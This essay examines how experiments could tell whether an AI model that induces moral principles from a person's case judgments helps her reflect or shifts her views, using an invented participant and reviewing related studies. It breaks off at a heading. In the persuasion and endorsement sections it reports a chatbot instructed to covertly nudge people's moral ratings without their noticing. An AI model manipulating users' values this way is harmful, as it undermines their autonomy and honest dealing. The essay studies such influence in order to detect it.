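# Experiments that separate help with moral reflection from influence by an AI model

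## How a model shows people principles drawn from their own judgments

Moral reflection means examining one's own moral views and changing them where they are inconsistent. People often do this by comparing their judgments about particular situations with the general rules they accept, and revising one or the other where they conflict. A large language model can now do part of this work. It reads a person's judgments about a list of situations, writes a general principle that seems to underlie them, and shows where the judgments and the principle conflict. The person then decides what to change.

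If someone's views fit together better after she sees these principles, she may have understood her own commitments more clearly, or she may have adopted a rule that came from the model, along with any moral leanings that shaped it. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by adding comparison groups, such as people who reflect without AI, and by measuring whether participants moved towards the model's own opinions.

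A case judgment is a person's verdict or rating on one described situation. An extracting model is a language model that reads a person's case judgments and writes a general moral rule to summarise them, called an induced principle. In the feedback loop, the person judges cases, sees an induced principle, and revises the judgments or the principle, once or repeatedly.

### The loop, step by step

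Suppose a participant, Ana, judges whether each of ten lies is wrong. The extracting model uses her answers to generate a summary of her view, "a lie is wrong unless it prevents serious harm", and shows it to her. This principle fits eight of her ten judgments.

| Case | Ana's verdict | Verdict under the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A man tells an armed attacker that the neighbour hiding in his house has left town | not wrong | not wrong |
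| 2. A woman tells a drunk friend that she cannot find his car keys | not wrong | not wrong |
| 3. A teacher tells pupils that a real fire alarm is a drill, to prevent a deadly crush | not wrong | not wrong |
| 4. A seller tells a buyer that a car with failing brakes is safe | wrong | wrong |
| 5. A job applicant claims a degree he does not have | wrong | wrong |
| 6. A student blames a broken computer for a late essay | wrong | wrong |
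| 7. An employee tells her manager that she wrote a colleague's report | wrong | wrong |
| 8. A man tells the police that he was driving, to save his brother a speeding fine | wrong | wrong |
| 9. A dinner guest tells the host that she enjoyed a bad meal | not wrong | wrong |
| 10. A surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries no risk, because she would otherwise refuse it and die | wrong | not wrong |

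Computer scientists have worked out the extraction step in some detail, mostly to summarise large sets of human preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model proposes many candidate principles that could explain a set of choices. The procedure then groups similar candidates, keeps one from each group, tests these against the original choices and discards those that do badly. The goal is a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct as many of the original choices as possible. Ana's principle would score 80 percent on that measure. The list has to be short because ten separate rules, one for each case, would score 100 percent without summarising anything.

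One person's ratings can be enough for a model to work from. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models compressed individual people's ratings into plain-language descriptions of their values, which kept at least 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings. The system in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) also uses the reasons people write down for their choices. If Ana had written beside case 10 that the patient has a right to decide about her own body, the extracting model would have had grounds for an exception that it could not infer from her verdict alone.

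Finding the conflicts takes more judgment than the table shows, because somebody has to apply the principle to each case and decide, for instance, whether a speeding fine counts as serious harm. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same set of principles in two ways, with a language-model judge and with a majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73 percent of the time. A conflict on Ana's screen may therefore come from how the model applies the principle. The principle is also one of many that would fit her verdicts about as well.

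Designers have tried several ways of showing people the summary. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a chatbot interviews people about what they attend to when they make a choice, writes the answer up as a "values card", and lets them edit it until they are satisfied. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people see a few short statements after every choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and can correct them.

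Ana can respond to her two conflicts in several ways. She can change a verdict and decide that the guest should not have lied about the meal. She can keep all ten verdicts and change the principle, perhaps to "a lie is wrong unless it prevents serious harm or is a small courtesy, and nobody may lie to obtain a patient's consent". That version is longer but fits every case. She can also leave a conflict unresolved because she does not yet know whether to give up the verdict or the principle.

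### Reflective equilibrium

Ana's freedom to revise either side comes from reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts case judgments and principles to each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman set out the idea for logic in 1955. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Goodman held that the particular inferences people are willing to make justify the rules of inference, and that the rules in turn justify those inferences. When a rule and an inference conflict, the reasoner gives up whichever they are more willing to abandon. Goodman granted that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

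John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with considered judgments, those a person makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer, and looked for principles that would account for them. He treated some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as "provisional fixed points" that a principle ought to match, though a sufficiently good principle could still overturn them.

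When a principle conflicts with a judgment, a person can revise either one, because either can be wrong. A judgment may come from habit, envy or a passing mood, and a principle that fits most of her other judgments gives her a reason to reconsider the one that doesn't fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as expressions of a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of that outlook. A principle that contradicts something she firmly believes may therefore be a poor representation.

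Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate this with an invented thinker, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. Oona sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust because she suspects it may come from envy of the very rich. She also narrows her belief that taxes should provide a good life for everyone to cover only education and healthcare. Then she changes the principle she has been testing from letting people keep what they deserve to letting them keep what they are entitled to. The new principle fits her revised judgments.

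Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match her initial judgments, making only small repairs to them. In the wide version, she also considers many rival principles and the arguments for and against each, and she may end up far from where she began. A feedback loop that shows Ana one principle, with no rivals or counterarguments, gives her a small part of the material the wide version calls for. But Rawls accepted that a person's sense of justice might shift radically in the process, so a large revision does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

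### Two changed verdicts

Ana now reads the principle, reconsiders the two judgments that conflict with it and changes both, deciding that the guest's lie was wrong and the surgeon's was not. All ten of her judgments now fit the principle, up from eight, so her coherence, meaning how well her judgments and principles fit together, has risen even by the simplest measure, a count of matches. Nobody can yet say whether she saw her own view more clearly or adopted the model's.

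Both accounts are believable. Ana may always have cared about harm above everything else and excused the dinner guest out of politeness, or she may have deferred to a confident sentence from a model that had read all her answers. The second account is hard to dismiss because her final verdicts on cases 9 and 10 depend on which of two well-fitting principles the model happened to produce. If it had written the longer one, with its exceptions for courtesy and for patients' consent, Ana would have met no conflict and had no reason to change anything.

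She might also have changed those verdicts without seeing a principle. In the studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants judged the same moral scenarios more than once and changed, on average, between 10 and 18 percent of their answers to the controversial ones. At that rate Ana would change one or two verdicts out of ten just because someone asked her again. If she changed two at random, the chance that they would be exactly the two conflicting cases would be 1 in 45. The real chance is probably higher, because the same studies found more instability where decisions were harder, and the cases that a simple principle fails to fit are often the hard ones.

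Seeing new cases can also change people's criteria. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), nine participants explained to a language-based system how they would decide dilemmas about which potential victims to spare. Some said their approach changed as they saw more scenarios, and one noticed that they needed new factors when the first ones were equal. Others kept the same rules throughout.

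Asking Ana what happened would not settle the matter either, as two interviews show. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people texted a chatbot for about a month. A language model then filled in a standard values questionnaire on each person's behalf, and the researchers showed participants its answers and reasoning. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The model had given it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he conceded that "this one is really true. I just don't think about it". The researchers treat this as automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. A woman in the same study had rated caring for nature 5, and the model had again given 2. She also gave ground, saying that she cared a lot but did little about it, and the researchers describe her response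 as a self-audit that led to a fair distinction. Both people gave ground after seeing the same difference in scores, so the researchers had to interpret which response was deference and which was reflection. Their readings may well be right, but nothing in the study's design could have proved them wrong.

A model may influence people even when it doesn't argue for a position. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) covers conversations in which the model set out considerations on both sides of a personal decision and left the choice to the participant. Participants' value priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal concerns. A model's summary of someone's verdicts could also influence that person through what it includes and how it is worded.

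### What researchers have tested so far

The experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closest to Ana's loop. In it, 450 people each made 20 choices between two actions in everyday moral dilemmas. One group only chose. The other two groups also saw three statements about their values with each choice, drawn from ten dimensions that a language model had found in the dilemmas, such as social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. One of these groups could keep or delete each statement, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". The researchers then built a statistical model of each person and tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. Adding people's corrections made the model more accurate, by 4.5 percentage points when people kept or deleted statements and by 2.3 when they moved them along the scale.

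So the corrections carried information about how people choose, but they do not show where that information came from. A participant who has just accepted that she prioritises moral integrity may choose accordingly in the next dilemma, which would also make her choices easier to predict. In a parallel study where 449 people chose between films, the keep-or-delete corrections did not improve accuracy, yet participants clearly preferred the profiles built from them. People's approval of a profile therefore does not guarantee that it predicts their choices better.

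Wojtowicz and colleagues set out to predict choices and did not measure whether anyone's judgments became more coherent. They had no unaided reflection group, in which people think again about the same cases for the same amount of time without a principle or text from an AI. They also had no group that received a mismatched principle, meaning one induced from another participant's judgments. The researchers did not hide the source of the statements or test participants again later. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine these four controls with principles that a model induced from people's own moral judgments.

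Researchers have used each control separately, though, in related kinds of study. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analyse a randomised trial in which some participants reflected on their careers with an AI agent while others answered nearly identical questions alone in writing. The trial also included a follow-up after one month. Daily surveys showed benefits in both groups, so without the writing group the agent would have looked successful. But in the larger of the two studies, which 224 people finished, the agent's users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had written alone.

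Studies of moral persuasion have used delayed tests and varied the stated source of advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated moral situations before and after talking to a chatbot, and again about two weeks later. The chatbot was instructed to nudge their ratings in a set direction without openly telling them to change, and a neutral chatbot served as the comparison. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

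Yun and colleagues ran a version of the mismatch control. A model wrote answers in each participant's name, drawing on the participant's own chats, on random values or on values opposite to theirs. Participants rated how much each answer was "like me" on a six-point scale, without knowing which kind it was. On personal questions, the answers drawn from their own chats averaged 4.83 and the opposite ones 2.27. Those based on random values averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale.

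## What counts as help and what counts as influence

Ana changed two of her ten verdicts after the extracting model showed her the principle "a lie is wrong unless it prevents serious harm". Someone who thinks the loop helped her could argue as follows:

1. After the feedback, Ana's judgments fit the principle better than before.
2. The model drew the principle from Ana's own judgments.
3. Ana endorses the result.
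4. So the loop made Ana more coherent on her own terms.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because all three would also be true if the model had influenced her.

### Better fit

A person can fit any rule perfectly by changing every judgment that conflicts with it. Suppose the model had shown Ana the rule "every lie is wrong", which matches six of her ten verdicts. If she then condemned the lies to the attacker, the drunk friend, the pupils and the dinner host, all ten would match, and her score would have risen by four instead of two. But she would have given up four judgments, including the one about the attacker, which she probably held more firmly than any rule about lying.

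Experimenters therefore need to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the revision preserves a person's starting judgments. Ana kept eight verdicts under the harm rule and would have kept six under the absolute rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Catherine Elgin's reason for giving starting judgments some weight, which is that a person's beliefs may support one another only because the person has ignored whatever counts against them. But reflective equilibrium also allows large revisions, so low faithfulness is a reason to look for influence but doesn't prove it.

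### A principle drawn from her own judgments

The model worked from Ana's verdicts, but they did not determine what it wrote. A rival rule is that a lie is wrong unless the person deceived would later agree to it. The drunk friend would agree once sober, and so would the pupils once they were safe. The car buyer, the employer, the teacher, the manager and the police would not. The host would probably agree that a kind word was the right thing to say. This rule conflicts with Ana's verdicts in two cases. The armed attacker would never agree, so the lie that protected the neighbour would be wrong, but Ana had excused it. The patient, alive because of the surgeon's lie, would presumably be glad of it, so that lie would be acceptable, but Ana had condemned it.

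The agreement rule therefore fits eight of Ana's ten verdicts, as many as the harm rule. Both conflict with her verdict on the surgeon. Under the harm rule she also has to reconsider her verdict on the dinner guest, and under the agreement rule, her verdict on the man who lied to the attacker. The rules also give different verdicts on cases she has not yet judged.

| New case | Wrong unless it prevents serious harm | Wrong unless the person deceived would later agree |
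|---|---|---|
| A woman tells her husband that she is working late, so that she can prepare his surprise party | wrong | not wrong |
| A daughter tells her nearly blind father, who will never accept that he should stop driving, that his car is beyond repair | not wrong | wrong |
| A mother tells a violent former husband that the children have moved abroad | not wrong | wrong |
| A landlord tells a tenant that a damp flat is dry | wrong | wrong |

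Ana excused the woman's lie about her drunk friend's keys, perhaps because it prevented a crash or because the friend would thank the woman in the morning. Both reasons support the same verdict, and Ana may not know which one was hers. If the model writes a rule about preventing harm and she accepts it, she now also has a view about the nearly blind father. That view came from the model's choice between two rules that fit her verdict equally well.

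Ana's ten verdicts place no logical constraint on her verdicts in four new cases, because all 16 possible combinations are consistent with them. A model can choose one combination only by preferring rules that are short and sound natural, and that preference comes from the model. Asking Ana about the father would separate these two rules, so more judgments help. But no finite list of judgments is enough, because two other rules can always agree on the list and disagree outside it. The model could also show Ana both rules and let her choose, which would give her part of the decision, although the model would still have selected the options.

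Researchers have run into this problem with real data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* warns that a well-performing set of principles is rarely unique, and that a principle can reproduce someone's choices without the person ever having used it. Clifford and colleagues had two language models extract principles from the same set of choices that people had made between chatbot answers. Principles from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat were largely about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while those from GPT-4o-mini leaned towards practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two sets correctly predicted 65.7 and 66.0 percent of choices that the models had not seen. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. The choices also came from many people and were mostly not moral verdicts. A single person's ten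 verdicts would constrain a model less than these choices did.

People also care about the reasons for a verdict, not just the verdict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but argued from the competing value. Another argued from the participant's value to the opposite option, and the third matched on both. When participants chose which advisor to ask, 40 percent of their choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, about 10 percentage points more than went to the one that shared only their decision. A principle that reproduces Ana's verdicts could therefore still misstate what she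 cares about.

The questions Ana answered partly shaped her ten verdicts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences while answering questions about them. In one classic result, people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the matching death rate. The paper concludes that asking people for a preference already influences it. If the list had described the surgeon as "saving a frightened patient", Ana might have given the model a different verdict to summarise.

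### Endorsement

Ana's approval matters, because in reflective equilibrium a principle has no force until the person accepts it. But people also approve of changes someone else engineered. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot that nudged people's moral ratings shifted them, unlike a neutral chatbot, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The 53 participants did not notice the nudging, and they rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that approval does not rule out influence. People will even defend answers they never gave if an experimenter tells them the answers were theirs.

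Asking Ana afterwards is also circular, because if the loop has taught her to care more about harm and less about courtesy, she will judge it by how well it deals with harm. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat endorsement as one of several conditions for acceptable AI influence on a person's values. The others are that the values stay coherent, rest on good evidence, remain protected against manipulation, and leave the person better able to act under uncertainty.

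### A contradiction, a loose phrase and a new consideration

Three invented exchanges show where the line between help and influence is easy to draw and where it isn't.

Suppose Ana wrote next to the case of the pupils that a lie that saves lives is never wrong. The model points out that she condemned the surgeon, whose lie saved a life. This is a clear case of help. Ana can check for herself that her remark and her verdict contradict each other, and she is free to withdraw either one. A model with opposite moral leanings would have found the same contradiction. The model could still influence her by choosing which contradictions to mention, for example by mentioning only those she could most easily remove by becoming stricter.

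Now suppose the model writes, "You think a lie is wrong when it fails to respect the other person." Ana agrees that this describes her view, as almost anyone would. The phrase can fit all ten verdicts, since one can always add that an armed attacker has forfeited some respect. Ana then asks about the nearly blind father, and the model answers that deceiving him disrespects his right to run his own life. Someone else could have used the same phrase to conclude that a daughter shows respect by keeping her father alive. The model added its own view when it applied the phrase, after Ana had agreed to it, so this is influence even though each step looked like a summary.

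Clifford and colleagues describe the same thing happening when a language model applies a list of principles. The model can smooth over vague wording, add criteria that the list lacks, and settle conflicts by its own background preferences. When two models both took a principle to apply to a choice, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72 percent of the time. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself about 80 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, and the rest comes from reading the same words differently. An experimenter can check a phrase like "respect" by asking several people to apply it to new cases before the model does. If their answers differ, Ana agreed to very little when she accepted the phrase.

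In the last exchange, the model says that a host who hears praise after every meal can no longer learn anything from praise. Ana had never considered this. She thinks about it for a day, looks for counterexamples, and decides that the dinner guest should not have lied.

On one view, Ana's change of verdict is influence because the model caused it, but causation alone is too broad a test. Ana would have kept her verdict if the model had said nothing, and the model chose which consideration to raise. It could have remarked instead that hosts expect politeness and discount it. A model that leans towards strict honesty could change many people's verdicts this way without saying anything false. However, Ana would also have missed the contradiction about the surgeon without the model, so by this test pointing it out would be influence too, as would most of what people learn from friends, teachers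 and novels.

Others would call it help, because a reason moved her and it doesn't matter where she heard it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) distinguish deferring, which is believing something because the advisor said it, from attending to reasons, which is judging for oneself what the advisor said. A person can attend to reasons even when she distrusts the advisor. The wide form of reflective equilibrium depends on such new material. In a passage reproduced in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls writes that someone who meets an appealing conception of justice may well revise judgments that don't quite fit it. On this view, a loop that only returned Ana's existing opinions would be worse. The view is weakest in assuming that Ana, or anyone else, can tell a reason that moved her from a fluent sentence that only sounded like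 one.

The remaining view is to withhold the label until we know whether Ana would have changed her verdict if the model had also mentioned the opposite consideration, whether she would have accepted an equally fluent bad reason, and whether she can explain the point in her own words a month later and apply it to a new case. This seems the best position for an experimenter, since each question suggests a test. But the tests can't settle Ana's own case, because she cannot hear the remark about praise both with and without its counterpart. They also don't remove the worry about selection. Even if each of a thousand people changed her mind for a reason she had properly weighed, the group could still drift towards the model's view because the model supplied reasons on only one side.

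### Deference or reasons: three experiments

Landes and colleagues tested whether people who revise a moral judgment after AI advice are deferring or weighing reasons. All three experiments used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one scenario, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

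In the first experiment, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Half the participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Within each half, some read egoistic advice and others altruistic advice. Those who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). Nobody answered before reading the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

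In the second experiment, 490 participants judged a dilemma, put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then saw its advice on the dilemma and judged again. The researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless to some of them when answering their questions. It told one participant with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the quality of this version at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, against 38.0 for the useful version. Everyone then read competent advice on the dilemma, which changed their judgments by about the same amount whichever version they had used. Answers shifted by 22.2 points on average after egoistic advice and by 14.8 after altruistic advice. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some ordinary wavering.

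The results so far are consistent with people weighing reasons and ignoring who gives them. The third experiment tested this. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the egoistic option. One group also read the same reasons as before, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and the last read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards egoism, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide case by case whether to defer, following a recommendation that seems good enough and dropping it if something is obviously wrong with it.

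That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The groups with good reasons and with no reasons moved 8.4 points on average, which implies a shift of roughly 10 points for good reasons. The experiment may have been too small to detect a gap of about three points. The egoistic reasons were also easy to guess. A person told to sell the laptop for $300 can think of the argument about money herself, and would then be weighing a reason that the AI prompted but never stated. None of the three experiments had a group that answered twice without a recommendation, so it is uncertain how much of the shift the recommendation caused.

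Other studies disagree about whether people follow advice more readily when it comes with an argument. In *Justification optional*, the published version of the trolley experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) report that an argument made no difference among 1,269 people, whether they believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. By contrast, in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia hear a supposed AI give answers that went against common moral opinion. Participants conformed much more when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification (a standardised difference of 0.80, large by the usual conventions).

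The two sets of results may be compatible. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is defensible, so a recommendation to do it seems good enough without a justification. An answer that most people find immoral does not seem good enough on its own, and several of Venerina's participants who heard no justification assumed that the AI was badly trained. A short justification may have removed that suspicion without anyone weighing it closely. If so, Ana's acceptance of a reasonable-sounding principle is weak evidence that she examined it. Asking her whether she did would add little, because in the third experiment of Landes and colleagues, participants who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but their judgments did not shift significantly further.

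### What an experiment can estimate

Since nobody can observe what Ana would have done without the principle, experimenters compare groups. They randomly assign people to read their own induced principle, read a mismatched one, reflect unaided, or answer again without doing any of these. Each person's score is the change in some outcome between their first and last answers, such as the number of verdicts that match the principle the model induced from their first answers. The model has to write a principle for everyone, including those who never see theirs, so that the scores are comparable. The average scores then give three differences.

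| Difference between groups | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Own principle minus mismatched principle | the effect of a principle fitting the reader's own judgments |
| Mismatched principle minus unaided reflection | the effect of reading a principle from an AI, whoever's judgments it summarises |
| Unaided reflection minus being asked again | the effect of spending time thinking |

The three add up to the whole effect of the loop compared with being asked again:

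own − asked again = (own − mismatched) + (mismatched − unaided) + (unaided − asked again)

The change in the group that people merely asked again is ordinary wavering, and the subtraction removes it.

Comparing people shown their own principle with people shown a mismatched one comes closest to measuring help, because the same model writes both kinds and any general persuasiveness in its prose should largely cancel out. The comparison does not remove the effect of choosing between the harm rule and the agreement rule, since that choice is part of Ana's own principle. To measure that effect, experimenters could induce two rival principles from each person's judgments and show one at random. If people who read harm rules later judge the nearly blind father's case differently from people who read agreement rules, the choice of rule caused the difference. A mismatched principle could also put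 people off, as the absurd reasons did in the study by Landes and colleagues, and that would make a person's own principle look more helpful than it is. Comparing the own-principle group with a group that reflects unaided guards against this.

The difference between mismatched principles and unaided reflection comes closest to measuring influence. A stranger's principle cannot summarise Ana's commitments, so if it raises her score, the cause must be something else, such as deference or a demand effect (a change people make because they guess what the experimenter wants). Some of the difference may still be help, because a stranger's principle can contain a consideration that is new to her and worth accepting.

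Counting matches with a person's induced principle also favours the own-principle group, because only its members have read the rule that the experimenters score them against. A fair comparison needs a measure of coherence that doesn't depend on a rule only one group has seen.

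## Measuring whether a person's judgments have become more coherent

The simplest score for coherence is the share of a person's case judgments that a principle accounts for. The harm rule accounts for 8 of Ana's 10 judgments. This score favours people who have read the rule, and it also favours any rule that gives a person's most common answer in every case. "Every lie is wrong" matches 6 of Ana's judgments only because she condemned 6 lies.

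Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a rule's accuracy on the cases a person called wrong and its accuracy on the cases she called not wrong. The blanket rule matches Ana's judgment on all six lies she condemned and none of the four she excused, so it scores 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. The harm rule matches her judgment on five of the six and three of the four, so it scores 79 percent.

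### Scores that need no principle

Experimenters can also score coherence from a person's answers alone, so they can use the same measure for people who saw a principle and people who didn't. One method uses matched pairs of cases that differ only in a feature the person considers morally irrelevant. The score is the share of pairs in which she gives different verdicts. Suppose Ana thinks the choice of excuse for a late essay makes no moral difference. If she condemns a student who lies about a broken computer but excuses one who lies about a stomach bug, she has contradicted herself. However, a person can score zero, the most coherent result, simply by condemning every lie.

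A more serious difficulty is deciding which features are irrelevant. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) uses two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill several workers unless someone acts. In Divert, a switch sends the car down a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In Drop, a switch opens a trap door that drops a man in front of the car, which kills him but saves five. Someone who would divert but not drop may believe that it is acceptable to cause a death as a side effect of saving others, but not as the means of saving them. Philosophers have defended that view for decades, and an experimenter who counts the two answers as a contradiction assumes that it is false.

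The 300 participants in this experiment changed their answers when they saw the cases together. Of those who saw only the Divert case, 75.5 percent said they would flip the switch, and of those who saw only the Drop case, 41 percent did. Other participants saw both emergencies unfolding at once and had time to flip one switch or neither. In that group 45 percent chose to drop the man, 37.2 percent did nothing and only 18.1 percent diverted the car. Some of the fall was bound to happen, because a third option takes answers from the other two. But among people who did not choose Drop, only about one in three diverted, compared with three in four who saw the Divert case alone. (The people left over may have been those most reluctant to act, so this comparison is rough.)

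Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who face both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but few people can state the distinction between side effects and means. If this explanation is right, written principles in a feedback loop may favour whichever moral views are easiest to write down, even when the model has no leaning of its own. Because of this result, experimenters must also show every group the same pairs of cases in the same arrangement.

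One test of coherence is whether a person's rankings are transitive. If Ana thinks the car seller's lie is worse than the job applicant's, and the applicant's worse than the student's, she should think the seller's worse than the student's. Experimenters have to ask about the lies two at a time, because a written ranking is always transitive. Three lies make three pairs and eight possible sets of answers, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists six of these as transitive. Someone who answers by tossing a coin therefore passes 75 percent of the time. With five lies, 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers are transitive, so the chance of passing by coin toss falls to about 12 percent.

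Careless slips cause the opposite error. A person with a steady ranking who presses the wrong button on one question in ten would produce a cycle in 9 percent of her sets of three options. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary on an earlier paper of the same name, objected to a simple numerical index of intransitivity because it was not based on a model of how people choose. The commentary reclassified the earlier paper's participants using models that allow for variable answers. One of these, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Testing this requires asking each question many times.

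People tend to pass such tests. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the moral choices of all 28 people in its study were consistent with a transitive preference plus noise. A stricter model, in which people rarely depart from a single ranking, fitted poorly. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied a more demanding standard from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences. Roughly, if someone's choices rank one outcome above another, they must not pick the lower-ranked outcome in a scenario where they could have had the higher one and saved more lives as well. Participants judged 21 versions of a war that a country could shorten by bombing civilians, with different numbers of soldiers at risk and different numbers saved for each civilian killed. Many chose compromises between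 soldier and civilian deaths, and their judgments satisfied the axiom.

These results make transitivity less useful for studying the feedback loop. If nearly everyone passes the transitivity test before seeing a principle, scores have little room to rise, though a person's answers could still become less noisy. Guzmán and colleagues also argue that deliberate reasoning can't explain the pattern they found and attribute it to intuition, so coherent moral judgments aren't evidence that a person has been reflecting.

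Experimenters can also describe the same case twice in different words, or list its options in a different order, and count how often the verdict stays the same. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, review one kind of rewording, which mentions either the lives saved or the lives lost. Researchers had long studied such effects by giving each wording to different people, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design cannot measure how large the effects are. Suppose 40 percent of one group condemn an action under the first wording and 40 percent of another group condemn it under the second. Perhaps nobody would have changed their verdict if given the other wording, or perhaps 80 percent would have, half in each direction. Experimenters can tell which only by giving both wordings to the same people.

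When experimenters ask a moral question in two wordings, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, so experimenters need to put other questions in between. People also sometimes change their answers when the wording stays the same. If someone changes 20 percent of her verdicts after a rewording, this ordinary wavering may explain much of the change. To find out how much, experimenters need a group that sees the same wording twice.

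A real gain in stability may not make judgments better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a language model by rewarding it for good moral arguments. The share of ambiguous dilemmas on which it reversed its verdict when the order of the options was swapped fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

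### Predicting verdicts on new cases

The experimenters test the person on held-out cases, which the extracting model never saw and she did not discuss. At the end of the loop, she states the principle she now accepts, and her score is the share of her verdicts on the held-out cases that match it. This penalises a principle built to fit one list, such as ten separate rules for ten lies, because it would predict nothing about an eleventh lie.

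Suppose the experimenters asked Ana about four more lies before the loop began and kept her answers from the model. She excused the woman planning a surprise party, the daughter of the nearly blind father and the mother hiding her children from a violent former husband, and she condemned the landlord. The harm rule matches all of these verdicts except the one on the party, while the agreement rule matches only those on the party and the landlord. The two rules fitted her original ten verdicts equally well, so the held-out cases give some reason to prefer the harm rule as a description of her view, but a weak one because there are only four. Even with 20 cases, if a rule matched three-quarters of one person's verdicts, the standard error of that match rate would be about 10 percentage points.

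When Ana gives the held-out verdicts matters more than how many she gives, because a rule she has just accepted may predict her later verdicts even if it doesn't describe what she thought before.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a reflective dialogue by predicting people's later judgments. In their main study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on land it shared with three others, and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model then proposed which features of the behaviour each person seemed to be relying on, and suggested others they might consider. People replied, then labelled 50 scenarios as respectful or not. For each person, a model given the whole dialogue predicted the labels on 20 scenarios it had not learned from. A comparison model received the person's explained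 examples without the reflective dialogue. The dialogue raised balanced accuracy from 59 to 68 percent.

Nine other people did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars, and accuracy rose from 53 to 65 percent. The estimated gain is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 27 points. Conventional machine learning did better on these dilemmas when it had more examples. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own examples reached 79 percent, while the dialogue system had used only six.

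Blair and colleagues take the results as evidence that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. If the system suggested to someone that a respectful character collects rubbish before apples, and she adopted the idea, the model given the dialogue would predict her new labels better than the comparison model, which did not have the suggestion. The gain could therefore come from drawing out what people already thought or from giving them new ideas. Collecting labels before the dialogue as well as after it would have helped to separate these explanations, because better prediction of the earlier labels could not result from a change that the dialogue caused.

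### A formula for reflective equilibrium

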